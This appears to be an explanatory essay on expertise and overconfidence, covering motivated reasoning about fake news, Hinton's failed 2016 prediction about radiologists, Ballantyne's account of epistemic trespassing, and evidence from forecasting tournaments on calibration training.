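Some of the best evidence that reasoning helps on political subjects comes from research on fake news. In 2019 Gordon Pennycook and David Rand showed people true and false headlines and asked how accurate each one was. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, the set of trick problems that philosophers excel at, were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their own politics. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for fake news mostly because they don't stop to think.

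This seems to contradict Kahan, but both could be right. In 2024 Mubashir Sultan and colleagues pooled 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged headlines. Better reasoners were better at telling true headlines from false ones, but they were also more likely than weaker reasoners to favour headlines that suited their politics.

A strong reasoner can be swayed more by politics than a weak one and still judge headlines more accurately, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a weak reasoner believes 60% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, while a strong reasoner believes 80% and 20%. These rates rise when a headline suits the reasoner's politics and fall when it doesn't, by five percentage points for the weak reasoner and ten for the strong one. The strong reasoner then believes 30% of the false headlines that suit his politics, and the weak reasoner believes 45% of those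 that suit hers. He also believes 70% of the true headlines that don't suit his politics, compared with 55% for her.

Judging headlines is also an easier test than judging climate policy. A moment's thought shows that many false headlines are absurd, but it can't tell anyone how much a tonne of carbon dioxide will warm the planet. Even clever people have to rely on others for that, and liberals and conservatives rely on different people. A better reasoner who follows politics closely will know her own side's arguments better and may drift further from the other side without making any error of logic.

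That would explain why surveys keep finding wider gaps among skilled people, although the experiments with tables mostly don't. PsyPost describes another such survey, which followed 1,267 Americans from February to July 2020 and found that Democrats and Republicans with higher cognitive ability disagreed more about the coronavirus. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, more numerate people were better at telling apart the results of two invented studies, but it was unclear whether numeracy changed how much they leaned towards their own view.

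Technical experts probably make fewer factual mistakes than other people on political questions but are about as partisan. People notice bias in others more readily than in themselves (the bias blind spot), so being right more often could easily convince experts that they have no bias.

### People who reject a scientific consensus

Matthew Motta and colleagues reported in 2018 that more than a third of the Americans they surveyed thought they knew at least as much as doctors about the causes of autism. This confidence was most common among people who knew least about autism and among those who believed false claims linking it to vaccines. In 2022 Nicholas Light and colleagues extended this work to seven subjects, including vaccines, evolution and genetically modified food, and found that the people most opposed to the scientific consensus scored lowest on knowledge and rated their own knowledge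 highest.

McIntosh and Della Sala object that such studies can measure the same thing twice. Suppose a test of autism facts has ten questions, two of them about vaccines. A supporter and an opponent of vaccination each get six of the other eight right, so they know equally much. But the supporter scores eight and the opponent six, because the opponent's view of vaccines leads to two wrong answers. If both guess that they scored seven, the opponent looks overconfident and the supporter looks modest.

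Motta's results have a second, similar problem. Someone who believes that vaccines cause autism must also believe that doctors are wrong about what causes it. It would be odd for her to say that doctors know more about the causes than she does, so her claim to know better partly restates her opinion of vaccines.

Light's study largely avoids the first problem because it tested science in general. A person's views on genetically modified food don't determine whether she knows that the centre of the Earth is hot. Self-rated knowledge isn't circular in this way either, so the finding that strong opponents rate their knowledge highly doesn't depend on what was on the test. That finding may still partly reflect how people answer surveys. People with strong opinions are likely to say they understand the subject, and the same people may choose the ends of every scale.

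Light and colleagues found the pattern weaker on subjects that divide people by party. This fits Kahan's survey, which found that among conservative-minded people, those with the highest science scores were the least worried about climate change. A retired engineer who disputes climate research is more likely to know a lot of science and distrust the scientists than to know little science, and these studies provide little evidence about how well such people judge their own knowledge.

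### Hinton's advice on radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. According to a forum post paraphrasing the speech, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, he reasoned that a machine can get far more experience than a person and added that there were already plenty of radiologists.

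The economist Joshua Gans was in the room when Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, and he remembers that the other AI researchers on stage did not object. Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription. Hinton's prediction that AI would read scans was about his own subject, but whether hospitals should stop training radiologists also depends on what radiologists do all day, the law, insurers and how many scans people will want. Hinton was not an expert on any of those.

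Hinton's technical forecast was too optimistic. He was clearly wrong about five years, but much closer at ten. In 2025, nine years after the speech, most AI tools for radiology still looked for one condition in one kind of image, so a radiologist who wanted help with everything she saw in a day would have had to switch between dozens of them. The tools have since become broader. Wu's *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) describes systems that measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and draft a first interpretation. In September 2026, *Science* published a general imaging model from Alibaba. A Chinese news report, Sina's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), called it the first to reach expert level.

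Hinton's prediction about jobs did not come true. The number of radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% over the decade, according to an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 open posts. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business, 2025) reported that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) cites weaker evidence, a shortage of 600 imaging technicians around San Francisco. Technicians operate the scanners, but Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the scans.

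Part of the growth has nothing to do with AI, since Americans are getting older and more of them have health insurance. But AI may have added to the work by making scans cheaper and faster. Radiologists' case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Even a perfect scan-reading machine would not have made Hinton's advice right. Gans cites an estimate that diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. The rest goes on things like supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the diagnosis and nothing else changed, hospitals would need two-thirds as many radiologists. If the number of cases also grew by a quarter, they would need

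1.25 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83

times as many as before. That might be a reason to train fewer radiologists, but not to stop.

The advice was also hard to reverse. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would have spent four years there and five or six in a radiology residency, finishing in 2025 or 2026, in the middle of the shortage. Wu also argues for continuing to train people because doctors can't safely hand a task to a machine unless they understand the task well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

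Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to read most scans together. Progress over the past year supports him on the direction. But his claim that he meant only image analysis doesn't quite fit his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, which makes sense only if reading images is nearly the whole job.

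One case can show that a brilliant technical expert may be badly wrong about the social effects of his own technology, but not how often this happens. This forecast became famous because it failed. If "completely obvious" meant 99% sure, even a perfectly calibrated person would be wrong about one such claim in a hundred. Todd's comparison of forecasts showed that AI researchers as a group have more recently made the opposite mistake and expected slower progress than occurred.

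The case also doesn't show that a different expert would have done better. Social scientists have a poor record of forecasting social change, as Grossmann's tournaments showed, and Gans says he found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it. He changed his mind about Hinton's advice when he and his co-authors, for a book on the economics of AI, looked into what radiologists do. They listed five jobs that people would still have to do with medical images, at least for a while, such as deciding which image to take and when to overrule the machine.

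Gans now treats radiologists as an early test of whether AI will displace workers. Their jobs were at obvious risk and they are thriving, so he is more confident that AI will not displace other workers. That is a lot to conclude from one profession, especially since radiologists have a protection that most workers lack. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

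## When is it reasonable for an expert to judge outside their field?

Hinton's advice about radiologists drew on several fields, and he was an expert in only one of them. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne argues in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) that people in this position should usually be much less sure of their answers than they are.

Ballantyne uses "trespassers" for people who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. On his account, an expert has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Experts can still be wrong, as Newton was about much of physics. A job title doesn't make someone an expert, and a field can be as small as a few questions, so a professor of medicine may be an outsider on most of medicine. Ballantyne doesn't object to a chemist looking into cancer treatment out of curiosity,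 but he does object when the chemist reaches a conclusion without the evidence or the skills.

### Questions that belong to several fields

Ballantyne's best-known examples are public figures, such as the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who called philosophy useless. But he thinks that ordinary researchers trespass all the time, because so many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a reliable answer takes evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs, for example, draws on geology, climatology, oceanography and palaeontology. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers who asked whether people have free will worked mainly with definitions and imaginary cases. Neuroscientists and psychologists have since run experiments on the question, so a philosopher who still uses only the older methods may now be trespassing.

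Suppose this philosopher is confident that nobody has free will, but knows that neuroscientists have relevant evidence she can't assess. She must then admit that she formed her view without some of what a reliable judgement requires. Ballantyne thinks this gives her a reason to be less confident, even though it isn't evidence about free will itself, unless she has a good reason to believe that the evidence she can't assess doesn't matter.

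The existence of evidence an expert hasn't seen is not enough reason for her to become less confident when she judges outside her field. Suppose someone looks at the sky and is 70% sure of rain, but knows there is a forecast she hasn't read. She might expect a two-in-three chance that the forecast will raise her confidence to 90% and a one-in-three chance that it will lower it to 30%. The average is still 70%, so she has no reason to change her estimate before she reads the forecast.

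Ballantyne compares a philosopher judging a question that extends beyond her field with a mechanic who has run a fairly reliable five-minute test on an engine. The mechanic can trust the result even though a slower test exists. Ballantyne argues that the philosopher can't assume her own method is reliable, because she knows the question needs more than her field can supply. His argument therefore depends on how reliable outsiders actually are. If she is right about 70% of the time when she says 70% on questions like this, she doesn't need to lower her confidence. Ballantyne leaves open how far an expert judging outside her field should lower her confidence, which also depends on how reliable outsiders are.

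### Excuses for trespassing

An expert might defend judging another field by saying that it has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this defense for astrology, whose practitioners have skills he lacks but no reliable method. However, he doubts that outsiders can often tell which fields are worthless. Many philosophers from other specialities have told him that the Gettier problem, a puzzle about how to define knowledge, is a complete waste of time.

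An expert judging a question outside her field might say that her own field's evidence settles it. She then has to explain why well-informed people still argue about it.

Ballantyne expects one of the most common excuses for judging outside one's field to be that good thinking works everywhere. The biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that he can't see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists lack. Psychologists have studied how well skills carry over for more than a century, and some do. In a 1941 experiment in Cincinnati, boys shot BB guns at an underwater target. Some had first heard an explanation of how water bends light. When the experimenters changed the target's depth, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others.

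Small changes to a task can stop a skill from carrying over. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare that had the same solution. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling peanuts in the street got similar sums wrong on paper at school.

A 1991 study by Samuel Wineburg comes closest to showing what happens when an expert changes fields. He asked historians and high school students to reconstruct the Battle of Lexington from contradictory documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other places and periods still beat the students, because they asked who had written each document and why. In Tetlock's forecasting research, people from other specialities also did much better than undergraduates, and the specialists did no better than they did. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018) conclude in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’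 Turf* that skills are less likely to transfer the further people move from their own field. On this evidence, a historian of China can say something useful about Lexington, but it's less clear that she can say anything useful about vaccines.

People can also apply a skill to problems it doesn't suit. Researchers included a trick question among middle school students' ordinary maths problems: a ship has 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, so how old is the captain? About three-quarters of the students gave a number. One who answered 36 said the problem was easy because he only had to add. An expert outside her field runs the same risk. Her usual method gives her an answer, and because it has so often been right, she may not notice that it doesn't suit the question. The people who worked out compound interest by a wrong rule were confident for much the same reason.

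Ballantyne attributes trespassers' confidence to the Dunning-Kruger effect, which he calls well confirmed. This is the weakest part of his case, because Kruger and Dunning made no claim about how the same person would do in different subjects. The Edinburgh puzzle study also found that weak performers were no worse than others at using what they knew to judge their answers. Ballantyne's further claim that some trespassers know just enough to feel confident has better support. Students in the finance course Atir and Dunning studied claimed more knowledge of invented terms after a semester than before it.

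A trespasser whose skills carry over still lacks the other field's evidence. In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley are more willing than Ballantyne to accept that skills carry over, but they think trespassers almost always also lack a sense of when to defer and to whom. People develop this sense through long experience in a field. A newcomer can read the main papers on a topic without knowing which ones specialists stopped believing years ago.

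Ballantyne leaves two respectable choices to an expert who trespasses on another field. She can learn that field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the neuroscience of free will, or she can stop giving confident answers to the whole question and keep to the part she knows. One way to do the second is to make a conditional claim. Hinton could have said that hospitals should train fewer radiologists if AI came to read scans better than people and if reading scans were most of a radiologist's job. People who know what radiologists do all day could then have judged whether the second condition held.

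### What the audience can't see

Ballantyne's reasoning is aimed at people who realise they are trespassing, and many never do. In *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, DiPaolo (2021) wants an account that also covers people who don't admit it, and in which the trespasser's expertise matters. He argues that trespassers abuse their expert authority and neglect how vulnerable novices are. A heart surgeon who gives her opinions on interest rates at dinner does little harm. If she says the same things on television after being introduced as one of the country's leading surgeons, viewers can't easily tell where her authority stops.

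DiPaolo's account doesn't depend on overconfidence. The surgeon could abuse her authority while knowing that she was guessing, or be overconfident in private without misleading anyone. His account is more useful for judging what experts should say in public, and Ballantyne's for judging what they should believe.

*Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that an expert witness who gives an opinion outside her field is still trespassing even if she says she isn't speaking as an expert. Jurors who have just heard her qualifications may give that opinion extra weight despite her disclaimer.

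### The case for outsiders

Calling an expert's judgment outside their field "epistemic trespassing" assumes that the question belongs to another field. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks why questions about God should belong to philosophers of religion, when clergy may know as much about the divine and sociologists have better methods for studying religion's effects on society. Several readers told him that many scholars of religious studies consider the philosophers the trespassers.

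Ballantyne's definition weakens this point somewhat, because it ties expertise to evidence and skills rather than to membership of a department. But someone still has to decide which evidence is relevant, and specialists have an interest in the answer. An economist who tells epidemiologists that they have ignored the cost of closing schools may be pointing out that their question was always hybridized, meaning that it needed evidence from both fields.

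Experts also judge questions outside their field as part of their ordinary work. Suppose a cancer specialist recommends a bone marrow transplant. The blood specialist in charge of the patient knows that he can't absorb food properly and that a transplant requires good nutrition, so she overrules the recommendation. Although she isn't a cancer specialist, she was right to judge the treatment because she had the evidence that mattered for this patient.

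Outsiders can solve problems that insiders couldn't. The drug company Eli Lilly started a firm called InnoCentive, which posted 21 problems online that Lilly's chemists had failed to solve. Outsiders solved just over a third of them. One solver was a lawyer, though he specialised in chemical patents and so wasn't far outside his field. We don't know how many attempts failed, so many outsiders may have been confident and wrong. Any such mistakes did little damage, because the company could check whether a proposed solution worked. Nobody can check a confident opinion about free will in the same way, and hospitals that followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have lost years of trainees before they could check whether he was right.

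### What happens to scientists who change subject

In a large study, Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far scientists' and inventors' new work departed from their own earlier work. They found that the further people moved, the less impact their new work had, a pattern they call the pivot penalty.

The pivot penalty fits the idea that expertise carries over badly, but it may have other causes. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, an anonymous reviewer of a 2025 version of the paper praised the data and suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might be partly responsible. The reviewer also questioned the analysis's use of journals instead of fields and thought the paper said too little about the benefits of changing direction. A physicist who takes up biology may also get fewer citations simply because biologists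 have never heard of her.

The impact of scientists' papers doesn't show how accurately they judged their own prospects. Suppose two physicists move into biology and both get half as many citations per paper as before. One expected this and moved because she found the subject interesting. The other expected to transform the field. Only the second was overconfident, though their citations fell equally. To learn whether the pivot penalty reflects overconfidence, researchers would have to ask scientists to predict how their next paper would do, then compare the errors of those who changed subject with the errors of those who stayed.

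### Linus Pauling and other famous cases

The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. According to Ballantyne, medical researchers concluded from studies that it did neither, and Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science. Vitamin C manufacturers helped pay for his campaign to promote the vitamin.

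Pauling's accusation is an extreme version of the excuse that the other field has nothing to offer, and it shows how easily a trespasser can use that excuse to dismiss results he dislikes. His case is worse than Hinton's because Hinton eventually conceded that he had spoken too broadly, whereas Pauling attacked the people who produced direct evidence against his claim. Still, specialists also cling to their theories when the results go against them, so Pauling's stubbornness may have had little to do with being a chemist.

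Nobel laureates who take up strange causes are familiar enough that people talk of "Nobel disease". A collection of such cases can't show that success in one field makes people reckless in others, as Socrates thought it did the craftsmen of Athens. Suppose 12 of 600 winners of the science prizes have crackpot opinions (the numbers are invented). To interpret that 2%, we need to know how many of 600 equally able scientists who never won have such opinions. If 12 do, the prize made no difference, and if 30 do, laureates are more sensible than their peers.

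Nobody is likely to find the 30, because newspapers don't report the medical opinions of chemists who haven't won a Nobel Prize. The collection also leaves out every laureate who didn't comment on other fields, or who did and was right. Ballantyne's example of Pauling illustrates trespassing well, but it doesn't show how common trespassing is or how often trespassers are wrong.

### An hour of training

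The best evidence on how to reduce overconfidence across many subjects comes from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. Its researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training in probability or none. The trainers taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions and to use statistical models where they could. They also warned people about overconfidence and gave them a quiz that showed how overconfident they were.

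*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed almost half a million forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years. It compared people's confidence in the outcome they thought most likely with how often that outcome happened.

| Group | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
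| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

An hour of forecasting training more than halved the overconfidence of people working alone, mostly by making them less sure. Working in teams mainly made people more accurate, and without training, its effect on overconfidence was small enough to be chance. Across four yearly tournaments, training also improved the Brier scores of people working alone by between 6% and 12%. That analysis included only people who had attempted more than 30 questions, which could overstate the benefit if training discouraged weaker forecasters from answering that many. Forecasts were more accurate when people reported comparing the event with similar past ones, but not when they reported using the training's advice on political analysis.

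These results bear on experts outside their field. About a quarter of the volunteers had doctorates, and the questions ranged from the next pope to Taiwan's presidential election, so nearly everyone must have been an outsider on most of them. Even without training, people working alone were only four points overconfident. Those who rated their own expertise on a question highly were hardly more accurate or better calibrated than the rest. In the year when volunteers compared themselves with others answering the same question, they placed themselves below the middle on average, so most didn't consider themselves experts.

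They were also volunteers who expected a score and could skip any question they didn't like. A surgeon giving opinions on television isn't scored, so the project's results don't show how much an hour of training would reduce her overconfidence about monetary policy. There is reason to doubt it would help much, since the calibration lesson for petroleum students improved their answers on general knowledge but made no detectable difference in their own subject.

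### Keeping score

Ballantyne says that an expert who judges outside her field and believes her skills carry over needs a track record in the new field. For example, if a classical pianist claims that he can play jazz like Oscar Peterson, it is sensible to ask him to play.

A record takes a long time to build. The average forecaster in the project answered 65 questions, and people were right about 63% of the time. Luck alone would typically shift one person's share of right answers by

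√(0.63 × 0.37 / 65) ≈ 0.06

or six percentage points. A score over 65 questions could therefore expose someone who was 20 points overconfident, but not someone who was four points overconfident. To bring luck down to about two points, she would need around 500 questions. Many of the opinions that worry Ballantyne can't produce a record at all, because nobody will ever mark them.

It's also unclear how much people learn from their scores. All the project's forecasters received scores, so there was no unscored group to compare them with. Their calibration improved during each year, but people with two or three years' experience were no better calibrated than newcomers. Scores did help the organizers decide whose forecasts to rely on. Mellers et al. report that putting the best forecasters together in elite teams, known as "tracking", improved both their calibration and their ability to tell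 likely events from unlikely ones.

### Explaining and asking

Writing out an explanation, as people did in the zipper experiments, seems to lower their confidence in general. That would help an overconfident outsider but make a well-calibrated one underconfident. The forecasting tournaments can't show whether this practice helps overall, because trained and untrained people wrote about the same number of explanations for their forecasts.

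Ballantyne suspects that nobody can answer most important questions without trespassing, or judging matters outside their own field, so his preferred remedy is never to do it alone. A colleague from the other field can test an outsider's answer and tell her whether it sounds right, which gives her some licence to judge. Ballantyne is himself a philosopher who draws on psychology to argue against the transfer of skills, and he works on the subject with Dunning, a psychologist.

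Choosing which colleague to trust is difficult. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that outsiders can't reliably pick the more trustworthy of two experts who disagree. Someone might prefer one expert because the other takes money from industry, but judging how much that money matters also takes expertise. An outsider with strong opinions can also keep looking until she finds a specialist who shares them.

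Outsiders can avoid part of this problem by asking experts to criticise their views. An engineer who wants to know which of two schools of economists is right about inflation has to choose between them. If she instead asks one economist from each school what is wrong with her own theory, and both name the same mistake, she can drop the theory without taking sides. Nobody in this literature has measured how much such a conversation improves an outsider's judgement. The closest evidence is that teamwork in the project produced about two more right answers in every hundred, but the teammates weren't specialists.
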